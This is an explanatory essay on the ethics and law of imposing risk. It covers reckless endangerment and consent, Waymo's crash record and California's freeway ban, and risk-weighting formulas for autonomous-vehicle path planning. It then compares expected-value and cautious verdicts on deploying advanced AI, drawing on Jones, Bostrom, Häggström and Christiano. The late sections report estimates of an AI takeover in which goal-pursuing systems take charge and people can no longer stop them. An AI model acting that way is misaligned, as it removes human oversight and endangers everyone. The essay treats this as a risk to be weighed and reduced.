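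Pennsylvania treats reckless endangerment as a misdemeanour. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* makes it a felony, but only if the person creates a grave risk of death in circumstances that show depraved indifference to human life. Moriarty estimated that about 60 percent of states had some such offence, usually with a maximum sentence of about a year. That is far less than the usual sentence for manslaughter. The law is therefore actualist to the extent that the punishment for the same reckless shot can depend heavily on whether it kills someone.

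Alexander and Ferzan reject this. They imagine twenty people who each fire at a victim to join a cult, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not whose. It is hard to care which of them was the killer. They would also punish someone who speeds round a blind bend as severely as if he had killed the people in an oncoming car, even if there was no car. They judge a person by the risk he believes he is taking, so they can condemn people who create no objective danger, which a theory that counts only objective chances cannot do. But they would also drop the requirement that the risk be substantial. Simons points out that this would make a criminal of a man who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt.

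### Agreeing to a risk

Consent matters in both civil and criminal courts, but with limits. In civil cases, a defence called assumption of risk may prevent someone who knowingly and freely accepted a danger from recovering damages for it. A baseball fan who sits near the field, for example, usually can't sue over a stray ball. Many American courts now treat some such cases as shared fault and only reduce the damages.

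Under the Model Penal Code, consent is a defence to causing or threatening bodily injury if the injury isn't serious or is a foreseeable hazard of a lawful sport. A boxer may therefore hit an opponent who has agreed to fight. But consent is no general defence to homicide. If the walker tells the woman to go ahead and shoot for fun, and she kills him, she can still be guilty of manslaughter. Consent can help justify a risk, though, as when a patient agrees to dangerous surgery.

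People are rarely asked to consent to everyday risks. Simons thinks that when a risk is extremely small, the people exposed often consent, or would if fully informed, and that this often justifies the risk. His example is Deborah, a character from Alexander and Ferzan's book, who drives carefully but barely enjoys it. Her slight pleasure may not outweigh even a tiny chance of killing somebody. But if other road users wouldn't object to careful driving for slight reasons, she does nothing wrong. This argument relies on hypothetical consent, so it has the weakness Hansson found, that someone has to decide which risks a fully informed person would accept.

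### Whether carelessness is a fault at all

In a 2008 Texas case, a driver talking on her phone noticed too late that she was passing the entrance to a highway. She cut off a truck and caused a crash that killed a passenger in another vehicle, and a court convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Alexander and Ferzan would abolish such convictions. They think we are not culpable for risks we are unaware of, and, as Jotwell quotes them, that a duty to notice and remember everything relevant is "an injunction no human being can comply with". *A Comment on Alexander, Ferzan and Morse* (2009) explains that, on their view, at the moment of acting a negligent person can't control her failure to think of the risk, and the law can't influence it. Alexander and Ferzan later defended the same position in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*.

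Their opponents answer that a person who had a fair chance to notice a danger is at fault for failing to notice it. Simons finds it implausible that an unaware person should always escape punishment, however obvious the risk or blameworthy the inattention. *Negligence and Culpability* takes the middle position that a negligent person can be blameworthy without deserving to suffer, and that the state may punish her, but only to a limited extent.

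Anyone who accepts punishment for negligence has to explain why recklessness is worse. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, thinks that accepting a risk as worth taking makes someone reckless, and that awareness of the risk isn't always necessary. Someone who attacks another person so violently that death is an obvious danger, but doesn't notice the danger, shows by that failure how little the victim's life matters to him. Greenberg, in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, objects that nobody can accept a risk without being aware of it. If my hammering is about to break through your wall, I may stop because I am tired, but I can stop for the sake of your wall only if I know about the danger. Greenberg thinks awareness matters because it puts a person in a better position to respond properly to a risk. The reckless shooter, unlike the negligent one, had a chance to hold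 her fire for the walker's sake.

### Judging people and ranking prospects

Greenberg's explanation concerns what the shooter could have done with her knowledge and leaves the walker's danger unchanged. A consequentialist can likewise reply that all four grades measure how much to blame or punish people, which is a separate question from how good or bad their acts' prospects were. Mill similarly held in *Utilitarianism* that a motive affects the worth of the person but not the morality of the action.

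A consequentialist can also defend the grades by their effects. Someone who wants the walker dead will probably try again and aim better, while someone who overlooked the path may only need to be told about it. Threats of punishment also work best on people who know they are taking a risk. Simons doubts that such effects explain why people deserve punishment. He imagines Dan, who believes deeply in non-violence but sometimes loses his temper and assaults his family. No criminal law could change Dan's behaviour, yet many people think he deserves punishment. A consequentialist might still punish him to protect his family or deter others, and Simons's objection is to her theory of punishment rather than her way of valuing risks.

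We can test the reply better by asking what a third person should do before anyone has acted. Suppose a ranger can prevent only one of two shots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a different walker. One shooter wants her walker dead, the other hasn't noticed the other walker, and neither will shoot again. The walkers are in equal danger, and it is hard to see why the intended victim has a stronger claim to the ranger's help. If the careless shot were slightly more dangerous, stopping the would-be murderer would leave the other walker facing the greater risk. In this case, purpose and awareness do seem to affect how we should judge the shooters and not which shot is worse, as the consequentialist says.

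The reply doesn't work for justifiability, because a jury has to decide whether a risk was worth taking before it can call anyone reckless for taking it. As Simons notes, the Code gives jurors little guidance on this, so they face the mixture appraisal problem themselves.

Consent can't be treated as relevant only to blame either. Suppose both shots are stunts for a film, and both shooters honestly and reasonably believe that their walkers have agreed to the danger, but only one walker has agreed and the other has refused. Neither shooter is more to blame, and the risks are equal, yet the ranger has a good reason to stop the shot that endangers the man who refused. Under a similar rule, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the surgeon means well and the operation would improve the patient's chances. A consequentialist can still count the refusal as making the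 outcome worse.

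## Driverless cars: many small risks, spread over everyone on the road

Most people who face a risk on the road were never asked whether they accept it. A passenger chooses to order a driverless taxi, but the people crossing the street in front of it have no say. These taxis are also among the few uses of AI whose dangers are frequent enough to measure, so they are a good test of what expected value gets right and what it leaves out.

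### 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, according to Waymo's own analysis, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55 crashes.

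The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's researchers took the human crashes from police reports and gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so the researchers also raised the human rate, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

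The figures leave out freeways, don't adjust for the time of day, and come from cities with little snow. Waymo also accepts that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.7 over this distance, and cars that were no safer would still have about a 7 percent chance of having none. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently checked about 50 million earlier miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than for human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin.

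The long-run argument for expected value, that luck cancels out over many cases, is strongest here. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, and chance would rarely change that total by more than about 60. Waymo's cars had about 182. A city with similar streets can therefore be almost certain that replacing human drivers with these cars will reduce injuries.

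But some taxi rides replace a bus trip or a walk, and these add traffic. A million extra miles add 0.67 injury crashes, while a million miles that replace human driving prevent 3.1. Total injury crashes therefore fall if more than about 18 percent of Waymo's miles replace human ones. The averaging could also fail because the same software drives the whole fleet, so one bad update could make every car more dangerous on the same day.

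### Who is in the remaining crashes

Waymo also sorts injury crashes by type. For each type, the table gives the number of crashes we would expect from human drivers over the same distance and the number Waymo's cars had.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
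| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Pedestrians benefited almost as much as any other group. Rear-end crashes only halved, so they make up more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo classifies, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The table doesn't show whether the injured people were in the taxi or in the other vehicle, or who was at fault.

Every group in the table does better on average, but some people within a group may still have worse prospects, so the table doesn't establish that ex ante Pareto favours the taxis. Suppose that road workers would have been the victims in two of the 93 pedestrian crashes, but were the victims in all seven of Waymo's. Pedestrian crashes would still have fallen by more than 90 percent, but the risk to road workers would have been three and a half times as high. This split is invented, but Waymo's totals can't rule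 it out. The totals rely on federal crash reports, which record only the worst injury in each crash and not how many people were injured.

### The freeway bar

California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, partly to protect road workers. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

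The freeway ban covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until the company corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

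The state acted because of the danger, without waiting for an injury, much as prosecutors can charge someone with reckless endangerment. An actualist who looked only at the harm on Highway 101 would have found nothing to object to. The 82 percent reduction doesn't count against the bar, because it was measured entirely on other kinds of road. Officials would need a freeway record to compare expected injuries on freeways, and Waymo says its mileage there is still too limited for a statistical comparison.

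### Passengers and bystanders

Hansson justified ordinary traffic as an exchange of risks, since most of the people whom drivers endanger also drive. Someone who never takes a driverless taxi gets no rides in exchange for the risk, but she gains if the taxis replace more dangerous drivers on her street, so the system could still work to her advantage, as Hansson requires. The road workers in the invented example would get no such benefit.

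Driverless cars operate with public permission rather than each bystander's consent. In April 2026, California adopted rules that strengthened oversight of driverless vehicles and allowed larger ones for freight and public transport (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Such rules give residents some collective control, but individual pedestrians still can't opt out of the risk.

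Carmakers also have a reason to favour their customers. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, describe a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger. They cite a survey in which most people judged cars that minimise total harm to be the most moral, but tended to prefer riding in one that would protect them whatever the harm to others. But in a representative German survey about ordinary traffic risks, Krügel found that participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

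### Scoring each path

Geisslinger and his co-authors proposed that the car's software distribute risk more fairly. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned the proposal into a working program that plans the car's path in four steps.

First, the program generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each one. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go. The harm depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, but not on anyone's age or sex. Mass matters a great deal because when a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram cyclist, the cyclist's speed changes 20 times as much as the car's.

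Next, the program sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a maximum, unless no acceptable path is left. It then gives each remaining path a cost for risk, which it adds to costs for discomfort and slow progress. Finally, the car starts along the cheapest path, and the program repeats the whole process a moment later. The cost for risk is:

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, so minimising it follows the expected value rule. J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of people. J_M is the worst harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence. J_R is a discount for people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The weights w determine how much each part counts.

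Neither fairness term would work alone, according to the 2021 paper. Equality alone would favour the certain deaths of two people over a 1 percent chance of a trivial injury to one of them. The worst-harm rule would let any number of people suffer a certain harm of 0.99 to spare one person a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1.

### Where the weights came from

The 2022 tests used equal weights as an example. For his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) took the weights from an online survey. Each of its nine questions offered two ways of distributing risk between two people. The table works through one of the questions.

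| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 | 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 |
| Person 2 | No risk | 20% chance of a harm of 1 |
| Average risk | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Difference in risk | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Worst harm | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cost with equal weights | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Cost with the survey's weights | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On average, the answers implied weights of 53.5 percent for total risk, 34.7 percent for the worst harm and 11.7 percent for equality. These weights favour option A, while equal weights produce a tie. Individual answers varied widely. The 247 participants whose answers Geisslinger used were mostly young German men who had found the survey through LinkedIn or a journal article, so they were a poor sample of road users.

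With these weights, the formula gives plausible answers in Hansson's repairman cases. Someone dies in the worst outcome of either option, so only average risk and equality matter. The repairman's 0.9 risk counts as much as about 1.3 expected deaths spread over many people. According to the formula, sparing him is therefore better if it causes one expected death among the others, but worse if it causes ten.

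The weights are harder to apply on the road, where collisions are much less likely than in the survey. If we divide every probability in the table by 100, the average risk and the difference in risk also shrink by a factor of 100, while the worst harm stays at 0.6 or 1. The worst harm then almost entirely determines the result, even though its weight is only about a third. Raising the worst harm to a power doesn't fix this, because a harm of 1 would still be 1.

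### What the simulations found

Geisslinger tested the method in 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them designed to be dangerous. He compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk, a standard planner that ignored risk, and planners that each used only one part of the formula. The table shows the total harm from the simulated crashes. The harm in the third column is also counted in the second, and includes harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

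| Planner | In the driverless car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

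Compared with the selfish planner, the combined method more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users. It raised the harm to the driverless car's passengers by 0.51, and the harm to everyone else, mainly people in other vehicles, by about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23.

Most of the improvement came from minimising total risk. Adding the two fairness terms lowered the harm to vulnerable road users by only another 0.08 and raised the total by 0.31. Differences this small may be due to chance, since the simulations produced few crashes. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger couldn't test the discount for responsibility.

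### Risk from the other side

According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that some of the formula's principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose each other.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add that Geisslinger's method estimates risk only from the driverless car's point of view, and that it therefore misses differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side and in how well each side can predict the other. The first criticism seems overstated, because the harm formula already distinguishes a cyclist from a car. The second is stronger, because a driver may not notice a driverless car in her blind spot even if its sensors are tracking her.

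Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to each of the other road users and minimises the average of the car's risk and theirs. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car took on 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk than a selfish one, while the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A purely altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger for little further benefit to the others. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and these drivers didn't react to the car. Still, the planner shifted risk away from other people without a separate term for fairness, which again suggests that much of the fairness comes from estimating everyone's risk well.

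### What the formulas leave out

Geisslinger's formula addresses two of Hansson's concerns. It accounts for how risk is distributed, and its discount for responsibility covers part of the relation between the people involved. It leaves out consent, so a passenger who ordered the car counts the same as a pedestrian who never agreed to it. It also leaves out who benefits. Because the formula favours faster paths, a passenger's saved time can outweigh a small extra risk to a cyclist, much as national benefits outweighed the neighbours' risks in Hansson's factory case.

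The equality term also compares only the people near the car at one moment. A courier who cycles past hundreds of cars a day could face a small and apparently fair risk from each, but a far larger total risk than anyone in those cars.

An engineer could add weights for consent or for past exposure, but somebody would have to choose those weights. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) points out that people in a liberal democracy hold reasonable but incompatible moral views about how to distribute such risks. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights, but they also say it is important to let users choose. If each passenger set her own weights, a pedestrian's safety would depend partly on who had ordered the car.

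## Advanced AI systems: benefits for many and a disputed chance of catastrophe

Officials can measure the danger from driverless taxis because crashes are common and each one hurts only a few people. Some AI researchers fear that a far more capable system could kill everyone in a single failure. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a failure by counting past cases, and there wouldn't be many trials over which good and bad luck could cancel out. An invented example with known odds shows how much the methods of valuing risk disagree even when nobody disputes the probabilities.

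### One deployment, several verdicts

Suppose a country of a million people can deploy a medical AI system. Without it, 2,000 people will certainly die of a disease this year, one at a time. The system would prevent these deaths, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths with the system is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

| Method | Loss without the system | Loss with the system | Verdict |
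|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 2,000 | 1,000 | Deploy |
| $10 million per expected death | $20 billion | $10 billion | Deploy |
| Risk-weighted, p² | 2,000 | 1,999 | Deploy, just |
| Risk-weighted, p³ | 2,000 | 2,997 | Don't deploy |
| Deaths in one event raised to the power 1.1 | 2,000 | 3,981 | Don't deploy |
| Deaths from a refused risk count three times, and everyone refuses | 2,000 | 3,000 | Don't deploy |

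With p², Buchak's rule favours deployment by the equivalent of only one death in 2,000, so anyone slightly more cautious will refuse. p³ is arguably too cautious, since it gives the worse half of the possibilities seven times the weight of the better half, and Buchak suggests a limit of about five. But p^2.5 stays within that limit and also rules out the system, with a loss of about 2,500. Her theory therefore allows two reasonable people who agree on every fact to disagree about deployment.

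The fifth row represents catastrophe aversion, and any power above about 1.05 gives the same verdict. With Rheinberger's estimate of 0.84 for road accidents, a million simultaneous deaths would be only as bad as 110,000 separate ones, and the case for deployment would be overwhelming. But people who chose between small road accidents probably did not have anything like this in mind. The British limit for industrial disasters, extended to a million deaths, would allow such an accident once in 100 million years. The system's 1 in 1,000 chance, even spread over a century, would exceed that limit a thousandfold, though the limit does not account for the 2,000 people the system would save.

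In the last row, a death from disease counts once because nobody imposed it. With these weights, the country may deploy the system as long as no more than half the population refuses the risk. The resemblance to majority rule depends entirely on counting a refused death three times. If it counted one and a half times, the country could deploy the system even if everybody refused.

### Whose lives the system saves

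None of these totals depends on who the 2,000 are. If the disease could strike anyone, the system lowers each person's risk of death from 0.002 to 0.001, and ex ante Pareto favours it. Even the most cautious resident, thinking only of her own survival, would want the system because it makes her less likely to die. A government that applied p³ to the total number of deaths would reject it, even though every resident wanted it for herself. The government might reply that residents also care whether their families and country survive, but each person's prospects would then have to include those concerns.

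Now suppose the 2,000 are patients whose names everyone knows. Their risk of death falls from 1 to 0.001, while the risk to the other 998,000 rises from 0 to 0.001. Ex ante Pareto no longer applies, because the healthy majority bears 998 of the 1,000 expected deaths and gets nothing in return. An ex ante priority view still favours deployment, because the patients' prospects are so much worse. A contractualist who compares individual complaints before the event also favours it, since a healthy person's complaint about a 1 in 1,000 risk is much weaker than a dying patient's.

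Hansson would ask whether the healthy belong to an equitable system that works to their advantage. They might belong to one if the country would take the same gamble for them when they fell ill. But a country that took that gamble for about 700 diseases in turn would more likely than not wipe itself out. A system of mutual aid that works well with ordinary medical risks can therefore be very bad for its members when each treatment endangers everyone.

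The compensation test also changes when the patients are known. Suppose everyone has a lifetime wealth of $5 million and values money as in the simple model of the value of a statistical life. The patients would give everything they own for the system, a total of $10 billion. Each healthy person would want about $10,000 to accept the risk, which also totals almost exactly $10 billion. At the standard price per life, the benefits were twice the costs, but in this version of the test they are nearly equal.

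A criminal court would ask whether the developer consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Halving the expected number of deaths is a serious justification, unless there was a safer way to get the same benefit. Suppose the 2,000 deaths would occur evenly over the year, and one more month of testing would halve the chance of catastrophe. The delay would lead to about 167 deaths but prevent 500 in expectation. Skipping the test would therefore be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. A developer who knew these figures and skipped it to beat a competitor would also have trouble justifying the risk in a criminal court. But no court would survive the catastrophe, so the law could deter it only by acting on the risk beforehand.

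### Growth against extinction

Economists have applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole. In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. He models a utilitarian planner who weighs faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. In a later summary, Jones (2025) reports that the planner would accept up to a 33 percent risk of extinction if the utility of consumption is logarithmic. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than this as people get richer, the largest acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less.

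Economists describe how fast extra consumption loses value with a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 or 3 in Jones's more cautious cases. For a simplified calculation, let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level, and let death have a utility of 0. With γ = 1, suppose that utility is 6 + ln(c), so life today is worth 6 and life with ten times the consumption is worth about 8.3. That gain justifies a risk of death of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28 percent, and further growth would justify more. With γ = 2, suppose that utility is 7 − 1/c. Life today is again worth 6, but no amount of consumption can raise its value to 7, so no economic boom could justify a risk above 1/7, or about 14 percent. Jones argues that people who already live well have little use for another television and would rather have more years of life.

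Jones's results change if AI also cures diseases. Even with γ = 3, his planner would accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI halved the death rate. Jones explains that each person dies either of cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters. Hansson would reject this step, because nobody inflicts cancer on a patient the way a company imposes the risk of its product.

Applying the earlier weight for refused risks to Jones's figure lowers the largest acceptable risk from 25 percent to 10 percent. If life without AI is worth 3, life with it is worth 4 and death is worth 0, the largest acceptable risk is 25 percent, as in his result. A person killed by AI loses the 3 she would otherwise have had. If that loss counts three times because she refused the risk, her outcome is worth 3 − 9 = −6 instead of 0. The break-even risk x then satisfies 4(1 − x) − 6x = 3, so x is 10 percent.

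Other versions of the model let people reduce the danger by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added growth without AI and the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best in certain cases. Binder (2021), in the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks, and warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make extinction less likely.

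### The price of a safer system

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by valuing a life at $10 million, the usual American figure. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, this would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to eliminate it, or about 1 percent to remove a fifth of it.

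Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In his full model, he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

This conclusion is consistent with his willingness to accept large risks. In the million-person example, valuing each life at $10 million favours deploying the system, but it also implies that residents should be willing to spend up to $10 billion to remove the remaining danger. A country that deployed the system but spent nothing on its safety would be ignoring that second implication.

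### The case for launching despite a high risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for warning about extinction, asks when people should launch an AI vastly more intelligent than humans. He considers only people alive now, not future generations. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares a launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

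His simplest model uses expected years of life. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The table gives the limit under other assumptions. The last row uses Bostrom's discounting formula, which counts each year of life for 3 percent less than the year before.

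| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 72% |

Caution about risk makes less difference here than in the million-person example. If we treat 40 and 1,400 years as certain amounts and apply Buchak's rule, the limit of 97 percent falls to 83 percent with p² and 69 percent with p³. Bostrom also tries counting extra years for less, at a rate typical of health studies, and again finds that his overall conclusions hold. Ordinary caution cannot outweigh such a large benefit, so his argument depends mostly on whether superintelligence would bring such long lives and whether the extra centuries should count so heavily.

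Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research cuts that chance by a tenth. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But a person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80 percent chance of saving her, so waiting also lowers her chance of being saved by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the first year removes 5 points of risk and lowers her chance of being saved by little more than 1 point, so the best delay is more than nine years.

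In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. This often favours building such a system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, and says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

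### Prospects of the old and the young

Individuals can be far from the average of 40 years. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. Launching would then raise the expected lifespan of someone with five years left if the risk is below 80 percent, but for someone with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the first person would want to launch and the second would not, so ex ante Pareto wouldn't settle whether to do it.

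Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour the young and a longer delay. One reason is that old people, when asked, often place a high value on living longer. Another is that life after 70 might no longer involve frailty.

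Whether people share the same fate also matters, but Bostrom's simplest model leaves this out. He notes that x can stand for the expected fraction of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. In that model, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen by lot, is as good as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Each person faces the same risk beforehand in both cases. But in the first case, we already know that almost everybody would lose decades of life so that a few could live for centuries. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument implies that anyone who gives priority to the worse off should reject such a launch, but the argument doesn't apply when everyone lives or dies together.

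The expected losses from extinction are far larger if we count people who don't yet exist. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström notes that a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive means 8,000 expected deaths. If we also count the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in future, an earlier estimate of Bostrom's, the figure rises to 10 billion. Häggström doesn't think we should take such products of tiny probabilities and enormous numbers literally, and he prefers to argue from the danger to people alive today.

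### What the critics dispute

Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected more to what it leaves out than to its arithmetic. They argued that a sum of life-years omits people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. One critic added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and doesn't hold that view all things considered. He also thought concern for children, which favours waiting, might be offset by concern for ageing parents.

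In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the attitude of Bostrom's paper reckless. He doubts that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030. He says it would be paternalistic to answer that such people misunderstand their own interests, and he can't support that kind of paternalism when the gamble may kill everyone. He is especially troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent.

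Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes this omission more noticeable. A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation would raise her life expectancy, but the patient decides whether to have it. Bostrom agreed in his replies to commenters, and said that an analysis can still inform her choice. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but one group's decision to build superintelligence would expose everyone else to the risk, whether or not they consented.

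### Whose estimate to use

These limits are useful only to someone who has a probability to compare with them, and informed people disagree enormously about that probability. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the next year as about 10 percent. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives his estimate over three years as close to even if AI companies take no active steps to prevent a takeover.

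The AI pioneer Yann LeCun put the chance of doom at less than 1 percent in 2023, as cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for expecting AI to destroy humanity. It suggests that if such doubts are right, poverty, global health and climate change may deserve more attention than this speculative threat.

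These numbers measure slightly different things. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that a takeover would kill many people, which is different from killing everyone. If one takeover in five would kill everyone, his 10 percent would imply a 2 percent chance of extinction within a year. That is at or above the limit for Jones's more cautious planner but far below Bostrom's. In the million-person example, expected value favours deployment only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2 percent. LeCun's "less than 1 percent" could be 0.1 percent or 0.9 percent, so even a sceptic's estimate doesn't settle that case.

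Even when an official gives the experts' estimates equal weight, the highest estimate largely determines the average. Averaging 0.1 percent and 2 percent gives 1.05 percent, which is more than ten times the lower figure and about half the higher one. Ex ante Pareto doesn't help if each resident relies on her own estimate, because those who expect a risk of 0.1 percent will think the system improves their prospects, while those who expect 2 percent will think it worsens them.

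Christiano's longer-range estimate also depends on what AI companies do, so it is partly a reason for precautions. In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that the companies should pause work on algorithms until they can keep their models and research from being stolen. Otherwise, he thought, a rival could take a superintelligent system, and its makers would be unable to slow down even if they saw it going wrong. An official who compared only the risk of launching now with the risk of never launching would overlook the option of pausing until security improves.

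Considering each decision separately can hide how large the total risk is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be slightly more likely than not. Häggström judges the present danger to be well above 10 percent and thinks developers should have to show before each release that the risk is small.

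### Who could agree for everyone

Nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole of humanity the way a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström cites Hansson's view that informed consent requires a right to opt out. Since giving everyone a veto would block any large project, Häggström instead asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he says the least we can ask for is the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

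A majority can still sacrifice a minority, so some theorists have looked for stricter conditions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose three reasons for a society to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately harms a minority, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they suggest letting a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable if the share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than one minus the group's share of the population.

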